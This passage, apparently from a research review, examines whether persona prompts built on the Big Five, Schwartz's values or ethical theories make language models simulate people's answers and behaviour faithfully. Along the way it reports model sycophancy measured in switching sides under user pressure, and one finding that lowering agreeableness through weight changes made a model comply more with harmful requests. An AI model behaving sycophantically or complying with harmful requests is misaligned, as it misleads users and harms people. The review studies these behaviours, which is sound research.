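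### How much do the reasons contribute?

Part of PB&J's advantage over simpler personas comes from whether the model answers in the first or third person. Joshi and colleagues had the simpler personas answer in the third person ("which answer would this person select?") and the personas with reasons answer in the first ("which answer would you select?"), because each did best that way. When GPT-4 answered in the third person instead, PB&J's accuracy with primal world beliefs fell from 54.4% to between 50.4% and 51.1%. The simpler persona scored 49.6% in the third person and 32.1% in the first.

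When both kinds of persona answer in the third person, the reasons add about one point instead of five. The reasons may mainly help GPT-4 to answer as somebody else. Without a persona, it often declined to give opinions on the grounds that it was an AI.

This matters for judging theories because any sensible text about the person might have the same effect. That would also explain why the different kinds of reasons gave such similar results for opinions.

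People's own reasons seem to help more. Joshi and colleagues asked 100 people to answer 30 survey questions and explain nine of their answers in their own words. GPT-4 then predicted their other 21 answers.

| Reasons in the persona | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 39.4% |
| Free-form, written by GPT-4 | 44.6% |
| Big Five, written by GPT-4 | 44.6% |
| Schwartz's values, written by GPT-4 | 45.3% |
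| Primal world beliefs, written by GPT-4 | 46.7% |
| Written by the people themselves | 48.5% |

People's own reasons contain information that no theory can supply. One respondent thought that modern medicine was worth the cost because a heart operation had given a favourite radio host another 20 years on the air. GPT-4 attributed the same opinion to a belief that the world is safe and cooperative. People's own reasons performed better than primal world beliefs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

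Both models are also old. This version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, and Mistral 7B was small even at its release. A current model might need less prompting to play a person, so the gain from free-form reasons could shrink. It might also be better at working out what someone's values imply, which could make the choice of theory matter more.

### One method for values, morals and traits

Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *IROTE*, applied one method to Schwartz's values, the five moral foundations and the Big Five. Their method searches for a short first-person description that makes a model express a chosen trait as strongly as possible. For security, one such description included "I mediate conflicts to maintain harmonious team dynamics". They look for the description *e* that maximises

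$$TC(e, E) + \beta\, I_e(v; y \mid x)$$

The first term rewards a description for keeping what the candidate descriptions in a set *E* have in common and dropping the rest. The second measures how clearly the model's answer *y* to a task *x* reveals the trait *v*. The number β balances the two. In practice, the model drafts ten candidates, answers sample questions with them, and rewrites the most successful ones over five rounds. The final description has at most 50 tokens (words or parts of words).

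Each cell below gives the score without a description and then with one. Higher is better except for moral violations.

| Framework | Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's values | Questionnaire, out of 10 | 7.4 → 8.2 | 6.8 → 8.4 | 7.0 → 8.5 |
| Schwartz's values | Answers on controversial topics, out of 100 | 32.7 → 80.0 | 32.5 → 56.6 | 33.6 → 92.7 |
| Moral foundations | Questionnaire, out of 10 | 8.0 → 9.0 | 8.0 → 9.2 | 7.5 → 9.3 |
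| Moral foundations | Violations when completing a sentence, out of 100 | 72.3 → 36.1 | 65.4 → 33.8 | 65.9 → 47.1 |
| Big Five | Questionnaire, out of 10 | 6.8 → 8.3 | 6.2 → 8.0 | 6.9 → 8.5 |
| Big Five | Stories, out of 5 | 3.1 → 4.4 | 3.7 → 4.5 | 3.6 → 4.6 |

The method had an effect with all three frameworks, both on questionnaires and in free writing, but the table doesn't show which works best. GPT-4o gained 59 points for values and 19 for morals, but the tests differ and there is no known way to convert points on one into points on the other. The values test prompts the model to express a value, while the morals test uses sentences designed to provoke it into violating one.

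The ranking would also depend on how the profile is written. Bai and colleagues compared their short descriptions with invented life stories. In GPT-4o, life stories raised the score for values on controversial topics to 93.1, slightly above the score with short descriptions, but barely reduced moral violations, from 65.9 to 62.2. A researcher who used only life stories might conclude that moral foundations have little effect on a model, even though they have a larger effect with short descriptions.

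Personas score higher for expressing a trait more intensely, not more realistically. One life story, meant to elicit a concern for purity, described a preacher's child from a small Midwestern town. When the model continued a scene in an art gallery, this persona was moved by a painting that others found blasphemous, and began to question its beliefs. Bai and colleagues treat this as a failure because it contradicts the trait, but it could also be a realistic portrait of a religious person. We would need real people's responses to tell which, and *IROTE* has none. It also did not test utilitarian or deontological personas.

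### Values paired with ethical theories

*Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) paired each of four value systems with each of eight ethical theories, including utilitarian and deontological ethics. Models had to reason with one of the 32 pairs before choosing between two moral judgements. The study did not use personas or Big Five traits. It scored answers against the labels in four test sets, so it measured agreement with a general standard rather than with a particular person.

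In a trial with two models, the best pair was Schwartz's values with care ethics, a theory centred on empathy and responsibility within relationships. It averaged 62.7% across the four test sets, while Moral Foundations Theory with deontology averaged 62.3%. The 0.4-point difference is far too small to favour either pair, since each pair's results varied by six or seven points. Because every prompt combined a value system with an ethical theory, the study doesn't show how well deontology or Schwartz's theory would work alone.

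Chakraborty and colleagues then gave the winning pair to 12 models and compared it with three simpler or more general instructions. These are the models' average accuracies:

| Test set | Answer only | Reason freely first | Schwartz and care ethics | First principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope: does a value support or oppose an act? | 68.5 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| UniMoral: everyday moral situations | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
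| MoralCoT: when is it acceptable to break a rule? | 58.3 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
| ETHICS: deontological judgements | 59.1 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 67.7 |

Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that, compared with answering directly, reasoning freely added 3.6 points and reasoning with the pair of theories added 3.7. Free reasoning alone therefore produced nearly all of the improvement in moral judgement that they credit to structured prompts with values and ethics. An instruction to reason from first principles, which names no value system or ethical theory, added 7.3 points.

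As the last row of the table shows, the pair made eight of the 12 models less accurate on the deontological test than free reasoning did. That makes sense, because care ethics focuses on what a relationship requires, while the test has models judge whether a duty or an excuse is valid. A prompt based on deontology would have an advantage on this test. The test set counts for a quarter of the average, so the ranking of the 32 pairs partly reflects which test sets the researchers chose.

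### Why a higher score may not mean a better framework

A framework can score higher than another because its wording is closer to the test questions. For example, one survey question in PB&J is about whether people are interested in visiting other countries. Describing a persona as open to experience suggests the answer much more strongly than describing it as benevolent. On a test about helping friends, the benevolent description would have the advantage.

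How well a profile matches a task depends on more than vocabulary. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model score people on various characteristics, using records of how they had played games for money. Other models then used these profiles to simulate new participants under new rules. In one kind of game, players chose how much to pay into a shared fund. In another, three players bargained over assets without knowing what the assets were worth to the others.

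The characteristics that most improved the simulation under one set of rules generally still helped when the rules changed. But profiles built from one kind of game helped unevenly with another kind, and sometimes made the simulation worse than using no profile. If two kinds of economic game need different profiles, a framework's success at predicting survey answers is weak evidence that it would best predict whether a manager dismisses an employee.

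Frameworks also differ in length and layout, and ten values take longer to define than five traits. Joshi and colleagues found almost no relation between the length of the reasons and accuracy (a correlation of 0.03), but they checked this only for opinions. They asked for a "brief" reason with the Big Five, Schwartz's values and primal world beliefs, but not with free-form reasons or life experiences. On films, the two versions without that word did worst with both models. Part of the apparent benefit of having a theory could therefore come from brevity.

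*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) cites a finding that just switching personas between prose and a bullet list can change cooperation rates by up to 76 percentage points, far more than any difference between theories in PB&J. A study that presents traits as a list of scores and values as a paragraph would therefore confound the effect of the framework with the effect of the layout.

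Then there is the quality of the profile. In PB&J, nobody measured the respondents' traits or values, so a poor result for the Big Five may mean that GPT-4 guessed the traits badly. Measured profiles contain errors too, and these weaken any link between the profile and behaviour. If behaviour is measured perfectly, the correlation we observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

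where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Suppose a trait and a value are both correlated with some behaviour at 0.30, but the trait scale has a reliability of 0.85 and the value scale 0.50. The observed correlations would be 0.28 and 0.21, and the trait would look like the better predictor. This is a realistic worry, because the BFI-2 has twelve items for each trait, while the Portrait Values Questionnaire has an average of four for each value.

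For *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation*, Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 124 Americans a two-hour survey and used parts of it to build personas that predicted answers to 72 other questions. With GPT-4o, personas based on demographics alone got 35.1% of answers right. Adding Big Five scores raised this to 38.6%, while adding people's accounts of their own lives and work instead raised it to 37.7%. Schwartz's values were among the things the personas had to predict, so the study doesn't compare them with the Big Five as a way of describing people.

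Their results also show that which method does best can depend on the measure. Adding the Big Five to personas gave slightly better accuracy than adding life accounts, but life accounts were much better at avoiding stereotypes. Personas built from demographics exaggerated the differences between demographic groups by 101%. Adding the Big Five reduced the exaggeration to 76%, while adding life accounts reduced it to 8%.

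### The control that is usually missing

None of these comparisons shows that a profile works because it describes the right person. The simplest check is to give the persona somebody else's profile. If accuracy hardly falls, the profile was helping for some general reason, such as making the model more willing to answer. What matters is the personal gain:

$$\text{personal gain} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{own profile}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{another person's profile}}$$

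With invented numbers, the check could reverse a ranking:

| Profile | Own profile | Another person's profile | Personal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five | 54% | 53% | 1 point |
| Schwartz's values | 53% | 49% | 4 points |

The Big Five has the higher accuracy here, but Schwartz's values tell the model more about the individual.

*Less Is Personal* (2026) uses several versions of this control for personalised language models, replacing a user's records with another user's records on similar content, a random user's records, or another user's whole profile. Matching the content matters because random records may do worse simply because they are off topic. For PB&J, researchers could swap in the reasons the model wrote for someone else who gave the same answer. They could also assign traits at random, for example by asking the model to explain a person's dissatisfaction at work by low neuroticism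 instead of high. If the predictions stayed as accurate, the theory's content would have contributed nothing to them.

Another useful control is a persona description that is irrelevant to the task. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) compared a risk-seeking persona with personas described as punctual or detail-oriented. In one comparison, answers moved away from neutral in 99% of samples with the risk-seeking persona and in 12% with the other two. The effect therefore came from the risk-seeking trait rather than from simply having a persona. A comparison of frameworks needs the same control, especially when one profile uses stronger language than another.

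### The missing three-way test

Several studies use two of the frameworks without comparing all three. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) lists Big Five scores, a person's top three Schwartz values, motivation and attitudes to risk on one profile card, but doesn't include an ethical theory. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) uses the Big Five, Schwartz's values and a list of character strengths to create simulated respondents for testing questionnaires.

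Garzon-Vico and colleagues come closest to including moral philosophy in their study of virtual executives. But they instructed the persona to prioritise either utilitarian or deontological ethics in its answers, so these ethics were part of the task and not competing descriptions of the person.

A fair test would start with several hundred people who had completed a Big Five questionnaire, a values questionnaire and the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, all of similar reliability. Researchers would write three profiles of each person, one for each framework, with the same length and layout, and add a swapped version of each. AI personas based on these profiles would then predict the same people's choices on tasks that favour different frameworks, such as planning a week's work, dividing money with a colleague, and deciding whether to break a promise to save jobs.

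Each framework would probably do best on the task closest to it, so its results on the other two would be more informative. If a values profile predicted both how people divide money and whether they break promises, while an ethical profile predicted only whether they break promises, that would be a reason to prefer values. Testing with profiles swapped between people would show whether that advantage came from information about the individual.

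## Do personas act on their profile or only describe themselves by it?

A persona prompt changes a model's answers about itself much more reliably than it changes the model's decisions. Decisions do change when the prompt comes close to describing them, as when a "cooperative" buyer gives up part of a refund. In tasks that share no vocabulary with the profile, the effect is often small or absent. People's questionnaire answers also predict any single action poorly, and some of the tasks were poor tests of the traits, so these results are weaker evidence against persona prompts than they seem.

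### Agreeable in the questionnaire only

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals). The models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. For risk-taking, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards brought rewards and bad ones penalties. A word-association task measured social bias. For honesty, the models answered factual questions and stated their confidence, then stated it again on review. The sycophancy task measured whether a model switched sides on a moral dilemma when it saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion.

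Without personas, only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, about what chance would give. The largest Qwen model was the one clear exception, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

The researchers then gave the models an agreeable persona and repeated the sycophancy task, and gave them a self-regulated persona and repeated the card game. They tested how well each measure revealed whether the persona was present, using logistic regression:

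$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + \beta z$$

Here *p* is the probability that an answer came from the persona, and *z* is the score on the measure in standard deviations. Raising *z* by one multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$, so if β is zero, the score doesn't help predict whether the answer came from the persona. The ranges below cover three ways of writing the persona prompt.

| Persona | Measure | β | Odds multiplied by |
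|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | 37 to 81 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.4 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 | 0.87 to 1.2 |

The self-report and behaviour figures aren't exactly comparable, because the regressions on self-reports included all six trait scores and those on behaviour included a single measure. This difference in method is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Sycophancy did rise significantly with at least one style of prompt, but even then it poorly predicted whether the persona was present.

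Neither task is an ideal test of its trait. Agreeable people are compassionate as well as accommodating, and compassion could lead them to stick to their judgement about a dilemma in which somebody gets hurt. Someone with good self-control might turn over the number of cards with the best expected return, which need not be small. In the refund dispute, by contrast, the prompt came close to an instruction on whether to concede, so the model could follow it even if it had no general pattern of agreeable behaviour.

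### What questionnaires predict in people

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the first study, later argued in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that its test was too hard. They point out that people's Big Five scores rarely correlate above about 0.20 with a specific behaviour. They tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, this time putting the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation.

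The Big Five still predicted almost nothing. Each combination of model, task and trait had about 54 observations, which gives roughly a 30% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20. If the correlations had been as strong as they are in people, about 27 of the 88 combinations should have been significant. Only three were, one of them in the expected direction, and chance alone would produce about four.

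However, the 54 observations all came from the same model, with different random seeds, temperature settings (which control how random the output is) and general instructions. This is more like testing one person 54 times than testing 54 people. Personality varied little between observations, so a low correlation is unsurprising.

Kocielnik and colleagues had more success with questions, based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, about what someone intends to do in a particular situation. One item for the card game was about intending to turn over cards carefully. The answers' correlation with behaviour was 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking. The average of 0.40 is within the range that psychologists find in people.

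For implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59, so personas that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes tended to give more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a mismatch because people who try hard to suppress a bias can show a similar reversal. Including this task lowers the average correlation to 0.25.

The other difficulty is that the model could read its own questionnaire answers while doing the task. A model that has just written that it will resist pressure may resist only to stay consistent with that text. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the questionnaire and the task into separate conversations, the link between answers and behaviour held for bias and honesty but broke down for sycophancy. Persona prompts made the self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not restore the link for sycophancy. This is stronger evidence against personas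 than the Big Five result, because the questions matched the behaviour being tested and the personas gave the models a profile to act on consistently.

Models also varied widely. In the same-conversation test, the average correlation was −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.75 for the newer Claude 4.5 Haiku. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the difference is a reason not to assume that results from 2025 apply to the models of late 2026. *The Personality Illusion* also left out reasoning models.

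Researchers can avoid a mismatch between questionnaire and task by writing the task from the questionnaire. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) took statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness and reworded them as advice. For example, "I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that an upset person try to put themselves in the other person's shoes. They wrote 2,262 realistic requests for advice, each with one course of action that fitted the statement and one that opposed it.

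The self-reports of 25 models were poor predictors of their recommendations, even though the questions and the task were about the same things. Models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive option. The test used no personas, however, and it measured advice to a stranger, which is different from acting.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also asked ten people about each case. Where people split evenly, a single model's repeated answers still agreed with each other more than 90% of the time on average. A simulated population has to reproduce people's disagreement as well as their average opinion, so its personas have to make the model's answers more varied.

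### Questionnaires that reveal what they measure

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue that the questions in these questionnaires make a model's self-reports orderly even when its behaviour isn't. They compared eight models' questionnaire answers with how likely each model was to write certain replies to 104 real requests, such as letters to an advice column. Each request had five possible replies. Earlier research had linked many of these replies to particular values and traits by asking 681 people to rate how similar each reply was to their own thinking.

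The score for a value or trait *c* is the average log-probability of the replies linked to it:

$$\text{score}_c = \underset{q}{\text{mean}}\left(\underset{r}{\text{mean}}\ \log P(r \mid q)\right)$$

The inner mean covers the replies to request *q* that are linked to *c*, and the outer mean covers all requests with at least one such reply. *P*(*r* | *q*) is the probability that the model answers *q* with exactly the text *r*. A model that favours benevolent replies should have a high benevolence score without being asked whether it is benevolent.

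The researchers then ranked each model's values and traits by both methods. The table shows the average rank correlations.

| Comparison | Schwartz's values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire with short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire with reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire with reply probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The Big Five figures are averages of widely scattered results, since a ranking of only five traits can change a lot by chance. But the gap also appears for values, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for reply length. People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so it was reasonable to expect some agreement.

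Models could easily tell what a questionnaire item measured. "Forgiving" clearly suggests agreeableness, whereas a reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend does not. On a scale where 1 is perfect recognition, the models averaged 0.69 to 0.83 for the questionnaires and 0.09 for the replies.

Song and colleagues then rewrote the items to hide what they measured. "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. For the Big Five, the intended trait had explained 49% of the variation in answers. After the rewrite it explained 24%, and the share fell in all eight models. For Schwartz's values, the share fell less, from 53% to 43%, and only five of the eight models showed a drop. Obvious wording therefore accounts for a good part of the apparent consistency in Big Five answers, and perhaps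 a smaller part in answers about values.

The probability of an exact reply depends on its phrasing as well as its message, which adds a lot of noise, so reply probabilities can't be taken to show a model's true character. They had no structure, and even people's ratings of the replies had only a weak one, with the intended value explaining 8% of the variation against about 2% by chance.

### Have the models seen the test before?

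A model can recognise an item because its meaning is obvious or because the questionnaire was in its training data. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure 21 models' training-data exposure to questionnaires on the Big Five, Schwartz's values, moral foundations and three "dark" traits.

| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | For comparison |
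|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item from its number (similarity, 1 is identical) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a mere definition of the trait |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword | 39% | 79% | No clear baseline |
| Say what an item measures (1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing, on the Big Five |
| Answer so as to get a given score (error in points) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing, on a five-point scale |

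The researchers see strong contamination in all of these results, but the first row shows that the average model's attempts to reproduce items matched them no better than a definition of the trait would. GPT-5 clearly remembered some of the text. The bottom two rows are weak evidence of memory, because a model that had never seen the questionnaire could work out that "talkative" measures extraversion and that agreeing would raise the score.

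For personas, it hardly matters which explanation is right. The usual check on a Big Five persona is a Big Five questionnaire, and a model that can produce any target score on request can pass it.

Song and colleagues assigned seven models personas such as a man, a woman, a left-wing person or a right-wing person, and compared the resulting shifts in Schwartz's values with differences between those groups in a large European survey. They measured agreement with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

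| Persona | Long values questionnaire | Reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Woman | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Average of all eight personas | 0.60 | −0.03 |

On the questionnaire, the personas shifted in roughly the right directions, but relative to the spread of the values, their shifts were three times as large as the differences between real groups, as we would expect from stereotypes. In the reply probabilities, the average similarity was about zero.

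Song and colleagues describe the reply shifts as incoherent, but the near-mirror-image numbers may have a more specific explanation. Men's and women's average values differ from the overall average in opposite directions. If adding any persona shifted the probabilities in much the same way, that shift would resemble one sex's pattern and the reverse of the other's. Comparing the male persona directly with the female one would cancel out this common shift and might reveal a weak human-like pattern. The personas were also demographic, so the model had to guess their values. A prompt that named the values could do better.

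### Stated values and chosen actions

Huang and colleagues did use prompts that named the values. They turned 3,000 Reddit requests for advice into multiple-choice questions, with each of the four options expressing a different Schwartz value. Without personas, models' stated values correlated weakly with the values they chose, and the correlation for people was only slightly higher. With just ten values to correlate, that difference is too small to mean much, so "knowing but not doing" seems to be about as true of people as of models.

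Huang and colleagues then named a value and asked four models which option best expressed it. The models were right 88.7% of the time. Accuracy fell when the prompt instead told the model to act as a person who strongly held the value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9% on average and 6.6% for achievement. The researchers call this "role-play resistance".

I find the opposite reading at least as natural. The personas still chose the matching action in the great majority of cases, and a real person who values achievement would sometimes choose something else. The more serious problem is that the high accuracy could come from surface cues. In one question, a father plans to take his three-year-old to his new partner's house without consulting the boy's mother. In one of the four options, the mother reminds him of the "family traditions and values" they agreed on. A persona described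 as valuing tradition could pick that option by matching the word "traditions", without being motivated by the value.

An apparent gap between judgement and action can also result from a principle. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models, acting as simulated participants, a case in which two patients need the same kidney and one has damaged his health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. They ran some of the models both with and without reasoning, and compared the answers with those of people in an earlier study.

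Models and people were asked which of two patients should get a kidney. They gave almost the same rating for how responsible one patient was for his past behaviour (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5). But people gave the kidney to the other patient 67.6% of the time, compared with 9.4% for reasoning models and 24.7% for other models. Most models chose at random. Models also rated deciding by past behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 and 3.9 out of 7).

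The models judged the patient responsible but held that responsibility should not decide who gets treated. These judgments are consistent, so Hosseini and colleagues don't regard them as a failure to act on a value. They do make the models poor stand-ins for the human participants, even though their first answers matched. Researchers would miss this difference if they checked only whether a persona assigns blame as a human does.

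The decisions also depended on morally relevant facts. Non-reasoning models gave the kidney to the other patient in 37.4% of cases when the drinker or smoker had known the risks, and in 12.6% when he could not have known them. None of the models had an ethical persona, so it is still unknown whether a prompt could make them accept the majority's principle and apply it.

### Effects on choices the profile should not touch

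A persona can also act on its profile where it shouldn't. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* presented five open models with everyday choices, such as one between a bright tangerine phone case and a dull pewter one. The persona's attitude to risk changed and everything else stayed the same. For a choice between two options, the unwanted effect is

$$S = |p_{\text{risk-seeking}} - p_{\text{cautious}}|$$

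where each *p* is the probability of choosing tangerine. If the risk-seeking persona chose it 70% of the time and the cautious one 40%, *S* would be 0.30. The study counted anything above 0.15 as a failure.

Some effect is reasonable if the prompt doesn't mention colour, since adventurous people might like bright colours. So the researchers also specified the user's colour preference in the prompt. When the prompt stated a strong preference for one kind of colour, at most 3.6% of the 477 test situations failed. When it stated that the user had no preference, between 37.7% and 76.3% failed, depending on the model. The researchers call this difference the neutrality gap.

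Irrelevant colours can distort an experiment on personas. In 60 choices between a volatile fund and a stable one, the prompt said that the user had no colour preference and that the brochure colours were random. When the volatile fund had a vivid label, risk-seeking personas were 95 percentage points more likely than cautious ones to choose it. When the labels were swapped, the difference was 69.5 points. Three of the five models accounted for this 25.5-point gap. Two of those three had correctly reported at least 97% of the time that the user had no colour preference, so asking them about it would not have revealed the problem.

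*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* judges personas against their prompts and has no human data on these choices. A real person without a favourite colour might also let their mood influence a forced choice. Still, an experimenter who changes one attribute wants to know what that attribute does. The same concern applies to the personality prompts that lowered a model's mathematics scores, and it can arise in more ways when a profile has five traits or ten values.

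### How stable are the answers?

A persona's profile can't explain much of its behaviour if the profile changes each time it is measured. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues used their PERSIST test suite to give open models Big Five and dark-trait questionnaires with the items in 250 different orders and output randomness turned off. Answers to a single item still had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale, even in models with over 400 billion parameters. Rewording the items increased the variation in the largest models.

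A trait score averages eight to ten items, though. If the variation in different items were independent, a standard deviation of 0.3 per item would shrink to

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{9}} = 0.1$$

for a nine-item trait, which is small. Changing the order may push related answers in the same direction, so the true figure is probably higher, but instability in single items is less alarming than it looks.

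Detailed personas didn't reliably make answers more consistent. A Buddhist monk persona gave steadier answers than the default assistant, while a persona with schizophrenia gave more variable ones, which may be because the model associates schizophrenia with variability. Reasoning before answering made most models less consistent. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model generates different justifications on different runs, which lead to different answers, so newer models that reason at length won't necessarily have more stable personalities.

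For moral profiles, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as 100 different personas, ten times each. They calculated two numbers:

$$R = \frac{1}{\bar{\sigma}}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \tau_q$$

Robustness, *R*, is high when a persona gives the same answers each time, because $\bar{\sigma}$, the average standard deviation over repetitions, is then low. Susceptibility, *S*, is high when personas answer differently from one another, because τ, the standard deviation between personas on question *q*, averaged over the set of questions *Q*, is then high.

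Robustness varied 33-fold between models, from about 3.3 to 108, with the Claude models far ahead. Susceptibility varied only from 0.66 to 1.04. On the questionnaire's scale from 0 to 5, the range in robustness means that repeated answers varied by between 0.01 and 0.30 points. Answers from different personas varied by at least 0.66 points, more than twice the noise in even the least robust models. The comparison is lenient, since Costa and colleagues kept the randomness low and did not reword the questions.

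Newer models without personas also gave repeatable answers. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, seven questionnaires five times each in English and Chinese. The answers were consistent enough to identify which model had produced them, but they shifted with the language and the instructions, whereas a real trait should remain stable across both. These results are consistent with PERSIST if a model's answers are stable under a fixed prompt and less stable when the prompt changes.

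### Which tests has each framework faced?

| Test of a motivational structure | Big Five | Schwartz's values | Utilitarian or deontological ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries over to behaviour the prompt does not name | Mixed results | Mostly questionnaires and transparent options | New dilemmas only |
| Opposed motives trade off | The theory names no opposed traits | Written answers only | No test with personas |
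| Survives rewording | Weaker when items hide the trait | Survives in some models | No test with personas |
| Leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged | Fails in some prompted models | No direct test | No direct test |

The Big Five's record looks worst partly because its tests have been the hardest. Agreeable personas were barely more sycophantic, but conscientious ones blamed people more in disputes, something their prompts never mentioned. Changing a model's weights may also carry over to behavior better than prompting does. For example, lowering agreeableness this way made a model comply more often with harmful requests.

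Schwartz's values have the best evidence on whether a persona's behaviour still matches its profile when the profile is reworded. Four of seven models kept most of the link between values and behaviour when the prompt contained only a completed questionnaire, though most of that behaviour was self-reported. In a money game with people, valuing power cancelled out the effect of valuing benevolence. There seems to be no comparable test of personas that hold both values.

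The strongest evidence that ethical theories carry over into behavior comes from a model that learned to choose as a utilitarian would and did so in new dilemmas without being told to. But the tests have mostly used dilemmas and statements about them. Shao and colleagues included the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, on which most of their models endorsed impartial concern for strangers and rejected instrumental harm. A model gives up nothing by agreeing that people should give a spare kidney to a stranger, and no study seems to have put a utilitarian persona in a task where helping strangers means giving up something its instructions tell it to keep.

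## What do a model's internal activations show?

Language models have internal representations of many of the traits, values and moral concerns in these theories, and changing those representations changes the models' answers. So personas do more than copy words from the prompt. But this does not show that a persona has stable goals, because a model that had only learned how people write about values would produce many of the same results. Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

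### Finding a direction and testing it

A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of one). An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. These numbers work like coordinates, so at each layer a token is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

A direction for agreeableness is the difference between the average activations for agreeable and disagreeable texts:

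$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{agreeable}} - \bar{a}_{\text{disagreeable}}$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2). The direction would be (4, 0), because only the first number differs between the two kinds of text. Researchers can then measure how far a new text lies along *v*, which they call probing. They can also add a multiple of *v* while the model is writing, which they call steering:

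$$a' = a + \alpha v$$

Probing shows that the activations contain information about the trait, and steering tests whether that information affects what the model writes. If adding *v* makes the answers more agreeable and subtracting it makes them less so, the direction causally influences the answers. But if the agreeable texts were also more polite, *v* would include politeness.

### Where personas differ

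*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 personas in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Five personas had a Big Five trait, five held an ethical position and four held a political one. A language model wrote 300 statements that fitted each persona and 300 that did not. The researchers recorded the three models' activations at the last token of each statement.

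The fitting and non-fitting statements were furthest apart in the last third of the layers. Cintas and colleagues infer that later layers encode the more abstract ideas about human values. However, activations in such models grow from layer to layer, which increases every distance. In Llama 3, the distance between agreeable and disagreeable statements rose from 0.4 near the start to 27.6 at the end. A separation score that ignores overall size, on which 0 means overlap and 1 is the maximum, rose only from 0.50 to 0.79. Later layers separate the statements better, but a layer near the start, which encodes little more than the words themselves, already separates them fairly well.

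The researchers then searched Llama 3's last layer for the activations that best identified each persona.

| Group of personas | Activations shared by the whole group | Activations unique to one persona |
|---|---|---|
| Five ethical positions | 17.6% | 0.4% to 1.4% |
| Four political positions | 9.4% | 2.1% to 5.5% |
| Big Five | 7.6% | 1.5% to 5.1% |

Political personas had the most distinct activations, but there were only four of them, and it is easier to be distinct in a group of four than in a group of five. The Big Five didn't have that advantage and were still much more distinct than the ethical positions.

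Cintas and colleagues single out utilitarianism and moral nihilism as an example of overlap. Utilitarians think everyone's welfare matters, while moral nihilists think nothing is right or wrong. But both would reject the statement "lying is always wrong". A utilitarian could say that no act is wrong in itself, and a nihilist that no act is wrong at all. The study looked for activations that separate what a persona accepts from what it rejects, so an activation that responds to the denial of fixed rules would help to identify both personas without representing any shared motive.

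The model's activations do distinguish the two. When the same method was used to pick out one position's statements from those of all the ethical positions, it was correct for 96% of the statements it selected as nihilist, 93% of those it selected as utilitarian, and only 44% of those it selected as deontological. It found only half of the utilitarian statements.

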